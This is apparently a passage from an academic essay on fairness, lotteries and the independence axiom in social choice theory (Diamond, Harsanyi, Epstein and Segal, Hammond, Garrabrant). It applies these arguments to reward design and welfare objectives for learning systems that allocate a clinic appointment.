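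Answering "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second is easy, but the answers conflict if the children are treated like the counties. The "no" is supposed to hold whatever is in the box. If the box contains the same donation to Northchester, naming Northchester makes that donation certain, while naming Southchester results in a fair toss between the counties. Someone who answers "no" must therefore be indifferent between a toss and a certainty. If the counties are replaced with the children, that indifference contradicts the "yes" to the first question. Diamond's side has to explain why the children differ from the counties or admit that the contents of the box matter.

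### Does rationality bind a society?

Harsanyi replied to Diamond and Sen in a 1975 paper subtitled "Do welfare economists have a special exemption from Bayesian rationality?" By Bayesian rationality he meant the axioms behind expected utility. He thought that if the independence axiom applies to a person choosing between gambles, it applies to a government too. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he called the axioms "absolutely inescapable" criteria for policy decisions.

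He had a point about most policy. A government choosing between two flood defences should ignore the years in which both would perform identically, for the same reason someone choosing between the apple coin and the banana coin can ignore tails. But Diamond's exemption is much narrower. In Epstein and Segal's version, society has to favour a toss only when two options are equally good overall and each has at least one person who prefers it. If everyone's ranking matches society's, their theory doesn't require society to violate independence.

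In those remaining cases the usual argument for independence is weaker. It relies on the two sides of the coin being separate, so that the chocolate you would have had on tails does nothing to the apple you get on heads. When heads gives the appointment to A, however, B can still ask whether the clinic ever gave B a chance, and the answer depends on what would have happened on tails. Epstein and Segal argue that possibilities which never came about have a much better claim to count in social choice than in a person's private gambles. (Nor would such a society want to toss again after A wins, because it would take into account the chance that B has already had.)

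Diamond's ranking has no cycles or gaps, and a numerical function can represent it. Calling it irrational therefore assumes that rational preferences must satisfy independence, which is the point in dispute.

### Does a lottery add any fairness?

Harsanyi's second reply was that a lottery does not create an equal allocation. After the toss, one person has the good and the other has nothing, just as if there had been no toss. Epstein and Segal answer only that they disagree, and that a theory can be coherent without Harsanyi's view. Philosophers have given Harsanyi's reply more attention.

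Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argued that utilitarianism does not adequately explain when fairness requires a random choice. On his view, fairness requires treating equal claims equally but does not require satisfying them. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his remark that fairness is perfect if every candidate gets the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. The clinic could therefore be perfectly fair by wasting the appointment, but that would help neither patient. A lottery is a compromise that wastes nothing and gives each patient "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", as Broome calls it, in the form of an equal chance.

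Henning, in *From Choice to Chance*, thinks this counts the same thing twice. Suppose that you are one of two people in mortal danger and that a rescuer can save only one. The rescuer will either toss a coin or save the person whose name is on a slip of paper, written earlier without any lottery. You think the name is equally likely to be yours or the other person's. Henning expects that you wouldn't pay anything to get the coin toss, because your prospects of survival are the same either way. A chance of rescue matters to you because you might be rescued, and once that possibility is counted, the chance itself adds no further benefit. Someone who dies is also no better off for having had a chance of rescue.

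This is a persuasive objection to the view that having had a chance compensates the loser, because the patients have no self-interested reason to sacrifice anything for a coin toss.

But Diamond's argument does not depend on a chance compensating the person who loses. In Epstein and Segal's theory, each person cares only about their own expected utility and is indifferent to tosses as such. The preference for the toss is a social preference, which depends on how expected utility is spread across people. Henning's argument is compatible with that preference and rules out only one explanation of it. He also rejects two other explanations, one based on fair procedure and one on what everybody would have reason to accept. He concludes that nobody has yet shown lotteries to be a duty, not that they are wrong.

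A weaker claim would be enough to favour the toss in the clinic case. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that any fairness a lottery adds should count only after fairness in the outcome. "A gets it" and "B gets it" are equally fair outcomes, so the fairness added by the toss would favour it even if that fairness could only break ties.

### Has nature already tossed the coin?

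In his third reply, Harsanyi grants, for the sake of argument, that chance can make an allocation fair. He then asks why an official lottery should be any fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Before birth, so to speak, each of us was as likely to become A as B, so a rule of always choosing A already gave everybody an equal chance.

*What's Fair is Fair* (2015), a post about school places on the blog The Big Questions, extends this reasoning to allocation by race. If parents may toss a coin after their children are born, they may presumably toss it before. If so, any past event with a random outcome should do just as well, and a child's race is such an event. Yet almost nobody thinks it fair to hand out school places by race. The blogger suspects that no method is fairer than any other, which would preserve Harsanyi's conclusion but also imply that allocation by race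 is no less fair than a draw.

A natural event can sometimes replace a coin. In *Taming Chance*, Elster (1987) cites a seventeenth-century book on lots in which two travellers who disagree about the road agree to follow the next bird that crosses their path. This works because neither traveller can predict or control the bird. Darius and his rivals for the Persian throne agreed to give it to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place, but Darius had arranged for his horse to meet a mare there beforehand, and he won. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) therefore prefers an artificial lottery wherever people suspect that the natural one is biased.

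The same test applies to an assistant that always names the first patient on the list. If someone shuffles the list fairly, each patient has an equal chance, even though the assistant never randomises. If the list is alphabetical, the assistant always chooses Aaronson over Zhang, and a patient who learns the rule may find a way to move up.

Epstein and Segal concede more to Harsanyi. They agree that nature's randomising can be enough, but unlike him, they think some randomising is desirable. Suppose society must draft one of two people who are identical except that one has green eyes and the other blue. If society has had a settled rule of drafting green-eyed people since before they were born, the chance that gave them their eye colour may already have served as the lottery, in which case they no longer have equal claims. If society is still indifferent about whom to draft, a lottery is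 strictly better than drafting either one outright. Their theory does not determine which description is correct, so it shows that Diamond's view is compatible with accepting some natural lotteries, but not which ones.

Epstein and Segal also apply the argument in reverse. In their example, surgeons can swap organs without risk or cost, and the state proposes to choose a healthy person at random and make them trade organs with a patient whose organ has failed. One person ends up with the failed organ either way, so a utilitarian who counts only the benefit of having a healthy organ is indifferent. Epstein and Segal can say that the swap makes things worse, because the two people no longer have equal claims to the healthy organ after one of them has fallen ill.

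### Keeping partiality out

Some reasons for drawing lots don't depend on the value of an equal chance. In 1841 the American ship William Brown hit an iceberg 250 miles from land. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Circuit Court Opinions*, its longboat was leaking and overloaded, and when the weather worsened about a day later, the crew threw 16 passengers and no crew members overboard. A passing ship rescued the rest the next morning.

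Alexander Holmes, the only one of these sailors whom the authorities could find, stood trial for manslaughter in *United States v. Holmes* (1842). Justice Henry Baldwin told the jury that when there is time to choose, people "in equal relations" should draw lots, because lots put those with equal rights on an equal footing and nothing else guards against "partiality and oppression". The defence argued that casting lots at midnight in a sinking boat was hardly practical, and that the crew's own principle was more humane because it spared the women and kept married couples together.

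Baldwin did not want everyone in the draw. In his view, sailors owe a duty to their passengers, so any sailors not needed to handle the boat had no right to save themselves at the passengers' expense. A lottery should be used only after unequal claims have been settled. The jury convicted Holmes but recommended mercy, and he received six months in prison and a $20 fine.

Someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's premises can still make the argument from partiality. If officials take bribes or favour their friends, letting them choose has worse results than a lottery, and an expected-utility calculation can include those results. Elster adds that when people cannot know who will get what, they have less reason to waste effort on manipulating the decision, although they also find it harder to plan their lives. These arguments do not require a toss to be better than either of its results when everything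 else is equal.

Lotteries are also an imperfect guard against bias. Somebody must decide to hold one and then abide by the result, and Al Hashmi's *Lotteries and Immigration* disputes the claim that lotteries are an ideal way to remove bias from the selection of immigrants. The draw itself can also be faulty. Elster reports that in the American draft lottery of 1940, none of the first 2,400 numbers drawn from 9,000 fell between 300 and 600. The probability of that in a properly mixed draw is below one in 10⁴⁰.

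### Epstein and Segal's theorem

Epstein and Segal worked out an alternative to the kind of social ranking that Diamond's example rules out. They keep expected utility for individuals, a Pareto condition and continuity, but they replace society's independence axiom with two others: mixture symmetry, which is weaker than independence, and randomization preference, which conflicts with it.

Mixture symmetry requires that if society ranks two lotteries, p and q, equally, then a mixture with probability α of p and 1 − α of q is as good as the mixture with those probabilities swapped. At the clinic, giving A a ⅔ chance and B a ⅓ chance must be as good as the reverse. If their claims balance, preferring either mixture would show a bias. Independence is stronger because it makes every mixture of p and q equally good.

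The axiom of randomization preference also concerns two lotteries, p and q, that society ranks equally. If at least one person strictly prefers p and another strictly prefers q, society must rank a fair coin toss between p and q strictly above either lottery. If everyone is indifferent between p and q, there are no competing claims and the axiom does not apply.

Epstein and Segal prove that preferences satisfy all these conditions if and only if a quadratic, strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave function W of people's expected utilities represents society's ranking. Quadratic means W is a sum of terms such as u₁, u₁² and u₁u₂, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. Strictly quasi-concave means the midpoint between two different, equally good lists of utilities always scores higher than either.

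Moving gradually from p to q changes everyone's expected utility at a constant rate, so a quadratic W traces a parabola. If W is equal at p and q, the parabola is symmetrical about the middle, as mixture symmetry requires. Quasi-concavity makes it bend downwards, so it peaks in the middle, at the fair toss.

One of their examples, for two people, is

W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. Giving A the appointment outright produces utilities of (1, 0), so

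W = λ(1 + 0) + 0 = λ.

A fair toss produces (½, ½), so

W = λ(¼ + ¼) + 2 × ¼ = (1 + λ)/2.

The toss scores (1 − λ)/2 higher than either result. The difference is zero at λ = 1, where W becomes (u₁ + u₂)² and gives the same ranking as the utilitarian sum.

Only the ranking that W produces is meaningful, so the size of this gap means little by itself. A better measure of society's concern for fairness is how much it would give up for a fair draw. Suppose that holding an even draw takes time and creates a risk w that the appointment lapses. Each patient then has a (1 − w)/2 chance of getting the appointment, and the draw is as good as giving it to A outright when (1 − w)² = 2λ/(1 + λ).

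| λ | W, A outright | W, fair toss | Risk of wasting the appointment at which the draw stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

When a draw has no drawback, the choice of λ hardly matters. If p is the probability of naming A, W equals λ + 2(1 − λ)p(1 − p). For any λ below 1, W ranks the clinic's policies by how close they are to an even split, as "twice the smaller chance" does. Because 2p(1 − p) is also the probability that two separate replies name different patients, a reward on pairs of outputs can express this goal.

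W depends only on expected utilities. If the clinic could divide the appointment and guarantee each patient a benefit of ½, W would be the same for the division and the toss, although only the division leaves the patients with equal benefits.

The more questionable axiom is mixture symmetry. If balanced claims justify swapping the probabilities of two equally good lotteries, they also seem to justify it when a third, equally good lottery is in the mixture. Epstein and Segal cannot accept this extension, because if the third lottery is simply q again, every mixture of p and q becomes equally good, and a coin toss is no better than either of its results. They reply that a second copy of q upsets the balance between p and q. That is reasonable, but the quadratic form then depends on a finer intuition than the one behind Diamond's example, so someone can prefer the toss at the clinic without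 accepting a quadratic W.

### Other places to put the concern for fairness

Society's preferences can still satisfy the independence axiom if the procedure counts as part of the outcome. The economist Edi Karni took this approach in 1996, redefining social states to include procedural fairness as the members of society understand it. "A gets the appointment after a fair draw" and "A gets it by decree" are then different states. Suppose that getting the appointment is worth 1 to a patient, losing a fair draw is worth 0.1 and losing by decree is worth 0. Utilities add up to 1.1 after a draw and 1 after a decree, so a Harsanyi-style sum favours the draw. Independence holds because the draw is no longer a mixture of the two decrees.

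Henning's objection applies here too, since someone still has to explain why the loser is 0.1 better off. The approach also does little to help a designer who wants to score single outputs, because the reply "A" does not show whether the draw was fair.

Karni and the economist Zvi Safra later attributed the concern for fairness to individuals. Segal explains that each person in their model has self-interested preferences, preferences about fairness, and actual preferences that show in their choices. Patient A might want the appointment and still favour a coin toss out of a sense of justice. If both patients preferred the toss to giving either of them the appointment for certain, the Pareto condition alone would require society to prefer it too.

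Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, keep independence for everyone but apply it only to the lotteries that each party faces. They start from another of Harsanyi's arguments, in which an impartial observer imagines not knowing which member of society she will be. She faces an imaginary lottery over identities, which they call accidents of birth, while the people she might become face real lotteries over outcomes, which they call life chances. Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between the clinic always choosing A and tossing a coin, because both give her a ½ chance of the appointment. If the clinic always chooses A, that chance depends on whether she turns out to be A. If it tosses a coin, she has a ½ chance whoever she turns out to be.

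Without the assumption that the two kinds of chance are equivalent, the observer's score for a lottery takes the form

V = Σ zᵢ φᵢ(Uᵢ),

where zᵢ is her probability of being person i, Uᵢ is that person's expected utility, and φᵢ is an increasing function that may be curved. Suppose φ is the square root for both patients. Always choosing A scores ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5, while the toss scores ½√½ + ½√½, or about 0.71. If φ is a straight line with φ(u) = u, both score 0.5.

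Grant and colleagues prove that these functions are concave (never curve upwards) exactly when the observer always likes life chances at least as much as accidents of birth. If she is indifferent between the two, she must be a utilitarian. Both results assume that whenever one person prefers one lottery to another, someone else prefers the reverse. Harsanyi's reply about nature's lottery therefore works only if an imaginary chance of having been someone else is as good as a real chance in one's own life, and Diamond's supporters have no reason to grant that.

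The curved functions need not favour tossing coins, because people can differ in their attitudes to risk and the observer has her own. If everyone in society hated uncertainty and she hardly minded it, she might prefer to take the risk herself, in imagination, and let people know their fates from birth. Grant and colleagues call such an observer an ex ante anti-egalitarian.

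## Does valuing the lottery lead to inconsistent choices?

Anyone who prefers a coin toss to giving A the appointment has to decide what to do after the coin lands. According to one objection, such a person can never stop tossing:

1. The clinic prefers a fair toss between A and B to giving A the appointment outright.
2. It tosses a coin and A wins.
3. It can now give A the appointment or toss again.
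4. By step 1, tossing again is better.
5. The same reasoning applies whoever wins next, so neither patient ever sees the doctor.

Repeated tossing may also leave both patients worse off. Suppose each toss takes a few minutes and creates a 1% risk that the appointment lapses. If fairness justifies that risk the first time, it seems to justify it every time. After 69 tosses, the appointment is more likely than not to have lapsed, and each patient's chance of getting it is about half what it would have been if the clinic had kept to the first result.

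Step 4 depends on the clinic facing the same choice after the toss as before it. The objection fails if the toss has changed something that matters.

### Hammond's two conditions

The economist Peter Hammond showed how much depends on that step. His argument concerns people who make plans and then carry them out in stages. Dynamic consistency requires them to do at each later stage what they originally planned to do. Consequentialism, in Hammond's sense, requires each choice to depend only on what can still happen. (In moral philosophy the word usually means that an act's results determine whether it is right, which is a different claim.)

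Together these two conditions lead to the independence axiom. Suppose that with probability α someone gets lottery N and has nothing to decide, and that otherwise they choose between L and M. Suppose also that they would choose M if L and M were all there was. When the choice arrives, N is no longer possible, so by consequentialism they choose M. By dynamic consistency, they must have planned to. So at the outset they preferred a mixture of N and M to the same mixture of N and L, whatever N was. (The argument also assumes that people rank plans by the overall probabilities they produce, which decision theorists call reduction.)

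In *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin, 2019), Hammond says he saw the connection in 1980. As an egalitarian, he had been uneasy that an allocation could give people equal prospects yet almost never produce equal results. He says that consequentialism "does by far the most work" among his axioms.

It is also the one that Diamond's supporters have most reason to reject. Once A wins the toss, B's chance has passed. A clinic that ignores that past chance will see two patients with equal claims and no history.

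### "You had your chance"

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another. She replies that he has had his chance. Fudenberg and Levine, in *Fairness, risk preferences and independence*, build on this example and Diamond's to show that even very weak concerns for fair chances conflict with the independence axiom.

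Machina explains that a risk someone has already borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it can still be relevant. Similarly, a mother may consider which child has already eaten a slice of cake when she hands out the next one.

Epstein and Segal turn the mother's reply into a rule. To compare the options that remain, compare the whole plans to which they belong, including the branches that did not happen. Applied to the clinic, the rule gives these results:

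| Plan | A's chance | B's chance | Twice the smaller chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss once and keep the result | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| If A wins, toss once more | ¼ | ¾ | ½ |
| Keep tossing until B wins | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss again whoever wins, then stop | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Benjamin is asking for the second plan. If his mother agrees every time he loses, she ends up following the third plan, and he is certain to get the treat. So if she prefers equal chances, she has a reason to refuse him. The fourth plan is fair, but its first toss makes no difference.

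*Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2025) also uses the split of three-quarters to one-quarter to explain why nobody should toss again. It distinguishes three ways of handling a plan. A myopic person does whatever seems best at each moment. A sophisticated person predicts their own later choices and plans around them. A resolute person sticks to the original plan.

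In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends every axiom of expected utility theory, including independence, and devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice. One common complaint is that resolute people must act against what they prefer at the moment of choice. This doesn't apply to a clinic that takes B's earlier chance into account, because after A wins the toss, the clinic wants to give A the appointment. It would be a serious problem if the clinic wanted to toss again and had to restrain itself.

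This defence does not cover every violation of independence. Suppose that, before choosing between Allais's tickets from the first section, people learn that the draw has ruled out tickets 35 to 100. Bradley and Stefánsson think that someone who wants to avoid risk or regret should now take the safe $2,400, whatever the other tickets would have paid. The safe option still removes all the risk, and abandoning an earlier plan to gamble would sacrifice nothing of value. At the clinic, a second toss after A's win would sacrifice something of value because it would make the overall procedure unequal.

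Hammond has two worries about letting past events affect choices. First, if a choice after a coin toss can differ from the same choice without one, then choices that involve no chance might also depend on their history, and his argument that people should have a consistent ranking of outcomes would fail. Second, he worries that nobody could make a decision without first asking what had preceded it, including any past resolutions.

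The second worry, a practical one for the clinic, is whether A's win in last month's draw gives B a stronger claim to this month's appointment. Epstein and Segal's theory specifies how each draw changes people's claims, but not when the record of draws should begin. The clinic has to choose that starting point separately, and different choices lead to different policies.

### What happens when society forgets the toss

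Epstein and Segal give a numerical example of what can go wrong. Two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. To either person, the unit of health is worth 10, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units of money are worth 3. Society ranks prospects by W = u₁u₂, the product of the two people's expected utilities.

The best plan is to toss a coin to decide who gets the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then expects ½ × 10 + 2 = 7, so W = 49.

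Suppose person 1 wins the health and society has not yet handed out the money. The table compares the best choice under W, applied afresh, with the best choice under an updated function, W*.

| Division of the money | u₁ | u₂ | W = u₁u₂ | W* = u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit each, as planned | 12 | 2 | 24 | 172 |
| Both units to the loser | 10 | 3 | 30 | 156 |
| Both units to the winner | 13 | 0 | 0 | 156 |

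If society applies W afresh after the toss, it abandons the plan and gives all the money to the loser, because 30 is more than 24. It would do so whoever won, so each person's prospect before the toss is ½ × 10 + ½ × 3 = 6.5, rather than the 7 they would have had if society had kept to the plan. Disregarding the toss therefore makes everyone's prospects worse and lowers society's own score from 49 to 42.25.

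The updated function comes from putting the other branch back in. If person 2 had won, the utilities would have been 2 and 12. The whole plan therefore scores

½(u₁ + 2) × ½(u₂ + 12) = ¼(u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂ + 24),

and dropping the constants, which don't affect the ranking, leaves W*. The winner's utility now has the larger weight because the loser had the better prospects on the other branch. Epstein and Segal show that this works in general: updating a quadratic function in this way always produces another quadratic function, and society always wants to carry out its original plan.

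Some people will still feel that the loser should get the money. Their objection is to W, which does not account for how unequal the results are. Applying W a second time is a poor fix because it leaves both people with worse prospects.

### Atlanta, Boston or California

The researcher Scott Garrabrant makes an argument with the same structure. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* quotes his complaint that the usual arguments for expected utility assume that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently".

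Garrabrant's example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would like living there much more than in either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't.

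Garrabrant ranks lotteries by a geometric average of the parties' expected utilities. When the parties have equal weights, this gives the same ranking as multiplying those utilities together. Suppose Alice's utilities for Atlanta, Boston and California are 5, 2 and 2, and Bob's are 1, 5 and 10.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Boston | 2 | 5 | 10 |
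| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.6 | 8.2 | 21.3 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 9 | 18 |

Boston beats Atlanta on its own but loses to it when each is the fallback for California, so the couple violates independence.

A critic might try to turn the couple into a money pump, someone whose preferences lead them to pay for a series of trades that leaves them no better off. The couple chooses the plan with Atlanta as the fallback, and the California offer doesn't come. The critic then proposes that they pay a penny to switch to Boston, expecting them to accept because they would choose Boston if California had never been possible.

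Garrabrant answers that they don't want to switch. Bob had an 80% chance of getting what he most wanted, and Atlanta is Alice's share of the bargain. *On The Independence Axiom* argues more generally that Hammond's two conditions together imply independence, but keeping to one's plans is enough to defeat this kind of pump. A sophisticated couple would do worse, because if they expected to give in and choose Boston, they might pay a lawyer to bind them to Atlanta when they could have kept to that plan for nothing.

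One of several objections readers have raised to Garrabrant's argument is that Bob should compensate Alice. If he could pay her enough to make Boston attractive to both of them, insisting on Atlanta would be wasteful. Garrabrant replies that he chose a large decision because adequate compensation might be impossible. The objection doesn't apply to the clinic either, unless the winner has something to offer the loser.

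Another objection is that a couple has no preferences and is merely two people using a decision rule. Garrabrant asks why Bob, who also has conflicting desires, should count as having preferences if the couple does not. Whether the couple has preferences makes little difference here, because a clinic's policy is also a decision rule, and the clinic must be able to carry it out without undermining itself.

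Garrabrant also considers a couple who never discussed a fallback. They had settled on California when the money for the job disappeared. He thinks they might still choose Atlanta, because they would have agreed to it if they had thought ahead. This is harder to accept because Bob, though he had good prospects, never agreed to give up Boston in return for them. A clinic that announces its draw in advance avoids this problem.

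### An option that is worse however the coin lands

Even if remembering the first toss rules out a second, there is still something odd about wanting the first. Compare the results on each side of the coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | A gets the appointment | B gets the appointment |
| Choose A | A gets the appointment | A gets the appointment |

If the coin lands heads, the two options have equally good results, and the same is true if it lands tails. Under statewise dominance, an option is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every possible state of the world. The principle therefore makes the two options equally good overall, and preferring the toss violates it.

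The violation is starker when fairness reduces the benefit. In a case from Bradley and Stefánsson, a decision maker can give a good to one person or toss a coin between two others, but the winner of the toss will receive slightly less of it. For example, the first person might get 30 minutes with a doctor, while the winner of the toss would get 29. The toss leads to a worse result whichever way the coin lands, yet someone who cares enough about spreading chances will choose it.

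If the coin picks the second patient, that person will also be tempted to switch to the first, because switching would gain a minute. If the clinic knows it will give in, it may as well not toss. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the toss gives both patients a chance, which has value, and that overriding the result would take that chance away. Keeping to the result can therefore be the best choice even after the coin has landed.

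Statewise dominance is very plausible when one person is gambling with their own money. When a gamble affects several people, Diamond's supporters reject it for the same reason they reject independence: people's chances matter as well as what they get. But they have to accept the lost minute, and they should be able to say how many lost minutes would be too many.

We can calculate when a concern for fair chances conflicts with the principle. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two people gets $100. Each person values this chance as much as receiving c dollars for sure, and society regards giving $100 to one person and nothing to the other as just as good as giving each of them e dollars. By the Pareto condition, the toss is as good as giving each person c dollars. The toss is therefore better than choosing someone outright if c is greater than e, and worse if c is less than e.

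If people are neutral about risk, c is 50. A society that dislikes inequality might have an e of 40, so it should toss the coin. But if people dislike risk so much that c is only 30, the same society should give someone the $100 outright. The two options are equally good, as dominance requires, only when c and e are equal. Harsanyi's premises guarantee that c and e are equal for two people with the same utilities, because they tie society's attitude toward inequality to people's attitudes toward risk.

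Bradley and Stefánsson attribute the preference for tossing a coin to the value of the chances themselves. They suggest that a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good. If a chance p of the appointment is worth √p to each patient, a toss gives them about 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total, while choosing A outright gives a total of 1, so even someone who only added up benefits would toss the coin. If a chance p is worth p², the toss gives a total of 0.5, and choosing outright is better.

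This account faces Henning's objection from the previous section, that a chance of rescue has no value beyond the rescue it may bring. It also supports equal chances only when people value chances alike. If a chance p is worth √p to A and p to B, total value is greatest when A has a ¼ chance and B has ¾, even though they have equal claims to the appointment. Someone who wants equal chances because the claims are equal would do better to treat equality as a social concern, as Epstein and Segal do.

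### Counting fairness as part of the outcome

Broome offers a way to prefer the toss without violating statewise dominance. Like Karni, he counts the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome, because being treated unfairly is something that happens to a person. The toss then leads to a fair outcome whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it is better in both states.

This also removes the reason to toss again. After A wins, giving A the appointment completes a fair draw, and another toss would spoil it. The clinic can still consider only future results, as consequentialism requires, because the description of each result now includes the relevant part of the past. Hammond told Mongin that it may be appropriate to count some measure of equity among the consequences, and mentioned that Broome and Machina had both discussed the idea. So his disagreement with Diamond's supporters is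 partly about where to record the past.

*On The Independence Axiom* objects that if outcomes can be redescribed to include anything, no choice could violate the independence axiom. Someone who seems to violate it in Allais's case would just be avoiding "$0 after turning down a sure $2,400", which is worse than an ordinary $0. Broome answers that two outcomes should count as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one. Some choices can then violate the axiom, but we can't use it to decide whether unfairness matters, because we have to decide that before we can tell whether a preference for the toss violates it.

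The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also poses a technical difficulty, because it requires a ranking of every lottery over the outcomes, including those that give one outcome for certain. No lottery can make the outcome "A gets the appointment after a fair draw" certain, since a draw that A is certain to win isn't fair. *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson 2015) instead uses a decision theory in which the value of what happens can depend explicitly on what could have happened.

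A reward designer still can't tell from the reply "A" whether the draw was fair, and asking the assistant to describe its procedure doesn't help. If "After a fair draw, A" earns a higher reward than "A", a policy can give the longer reply every time without drawing anything.

The reward could instead depend on the policy's actual probabilities. Suppose either name earns 1 + 0.1F(π), where F is twice the smaller of the two patients' chances. The expected reward is then

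Σ π(y)(1 + 0.1F(π)) = 1 + 0.1F(π).

This has the form of an average, but the reward for "A" now depends on the policy, so it is still a distribution-level objective.

A designer can make the fairness of the draw visible by moving the draw outside the model. The clinic's software could toss a coin and include the result in the prompt, with an instruction to name A on heads and B on tails. Each prompt then has one correct answer, so an ordinary output-level reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for the other is enough. The patients still have equal chances if the coin is fair and nobody can toss it again.

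### A reviewer that forgets the plan

Suppose the clinic's assistant does the randomising itself by drafting a name, with equal chances for A and B, and then reviews the draft before sending it. The review is a second stage of choice, and it can undo the lottery in the same ways a second toss can.

If the reviewer sees only the prompt and the draft, it cannot detect that the draft was drawn at random. If training noise makes it score A slightly higher than B, and it replaces any draft it can improve on, it will change every "B" to "A". A system that samples four drafts and keeps the one with the highest score will name A about 94% of the time, because it will name B only if all four drafts do.

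A reviewer trained to care about fairness might do no better. If a draft says "A", the reviewer could reason that B deserves a chance too and ask for a new draft. If it does this once for "A" and never for "B", B's chance rises to ¾.

More generally, suppose the reviewer rejects "A" drafts with probability a and "B" drafts with probability b, and the assistant keeps drafting until the reviewer accepts one. A's final chance is

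(1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b)).

The split stays even only if "A" and "B" drafts are rejected at the same rate. Rejecting a fifth of the "A" drafts and none of the "B" drafts reduces A's chance to 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. A user who asks again until a favoured name comes up can also skew the result.

Epstein and Segal's rule suggests that the reviewer should instead take into account that the draft came from a fair draw, and judge a change by how making the same kind of change every time would affect both patients' chances. If the draft names A and nothing is wrong with it, the reviewer should send it. The reviewer can still correct a real mistake, such as naming a patient who has already cancelled, because that patient no longer has an equal claim.

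## Should a learning system equalise people's chances or their results?

If a clinic has one appointment and two patients, one patient must go without. Many learning systems have more options. Software that plans a nurse's visits for a year can alternate between two patients, split each visit between them, or toss a coin and send the nurse to the winner all year. Each patient's expected amount of care is the same under all three plans, but the coin toss leaves one patient with no care.

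### Averaging before or after the welfare function

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one complete run of a system, such as the nurse's year, and the return is the total reward from that run. When a system affects several people, the return G is a list with one number for each person, and a welfare function W turns the list into a single score. Designers who dislike inequality usually choose a concave W, which means that the midpoint between two lists scores at least as high as the average of their scores.

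They can then train on either of two objectives:

- Welfare of expected returns, W(E[G]): average each person's return over all possible episodes, then apply W to the averages. This scores people's prospects, ex ante.
- Expected welfare, E[W(G)]: apply W to the results of each episode, then average the scores. This scores people's results, ex post.

Suppose an episode ends in list g or list h with equal chances. Concavity means that

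W(½g + ½h) ≥ ½W(g) + ½W(h).

For any number of lists with any probabilities, Jensen's inequality gives W(E[G]) ≥ E[W(G)]. The left side is the welfare of expected returns and the right side is expected welfare. The two are equal if the results never vary or if W is a plain sum.

Expected welfare is an output-level reward that treats a whole episode as the output, because W(G) depends only on what happened in that episode. Like any such reward, it can never rate a coin toss above both of its possible results. Nobody can score the welfare of expected returns one episode at a time, because a single episode does not show what chances people had.

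Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the objectives rank two policies differently. Their W is Nash welfare, the geometric mean of people's returns, which for two people is √(u₁u₂). One policy gives the two people (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chances. The other always gives each of them slightly less than 0.5, say 0.45.

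| Policy | Results | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 | 0 |
| Share | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Always favour A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Welfare of expected returns ranks the coin toss first, while expected welfare ranks sharing first. Expected welfare also gives the coin toss the same score as always favouring A. It therefore cannot distinguish between policies at the clinic, where sharing is impossible and every policy scores 0.

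### The case for fairness in every episode

Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode but fair on average. They imagine a delivery company whose system maximises completed deliveries and neglects hard-to-reach places. The engineers raise the reward for those places, and the system starts to neglect others.

Fairness in every episode is easier to score than fairness in expected returns, but harder to maximise. To prove that it is hard, Fan and colleagues consider a system that hands out indivisible items one at a time. Maximising Nash welfare in each episode is then the same problem as finding the best division of the items, and no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best division unless P = NP. An efficient method does exist for maximising the Nash welfare of expected returns. Chances are easier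 to divide than items, since a policy can give someone a 30% chance of getting a piano even though the piano itself can't be split.

Fairness in every episode can also require memory. In another of their examples, set out here with ten people, chance first gives one person 1 unit. The system then gives 1 unit to everyone except one person of its choice. If it remembers who got the first unit, it can leave that person out, and everybody ends with 1. A system without memory has to guess. It guesses right a tenth of the time, and otherwise somebody ends with nothing, so its expected Nash welfare is 0.1 rather than 1. But if it guesses at random, each person's expected total is 1 unit, so its welfare of expected returns is 1, the same as with memory.

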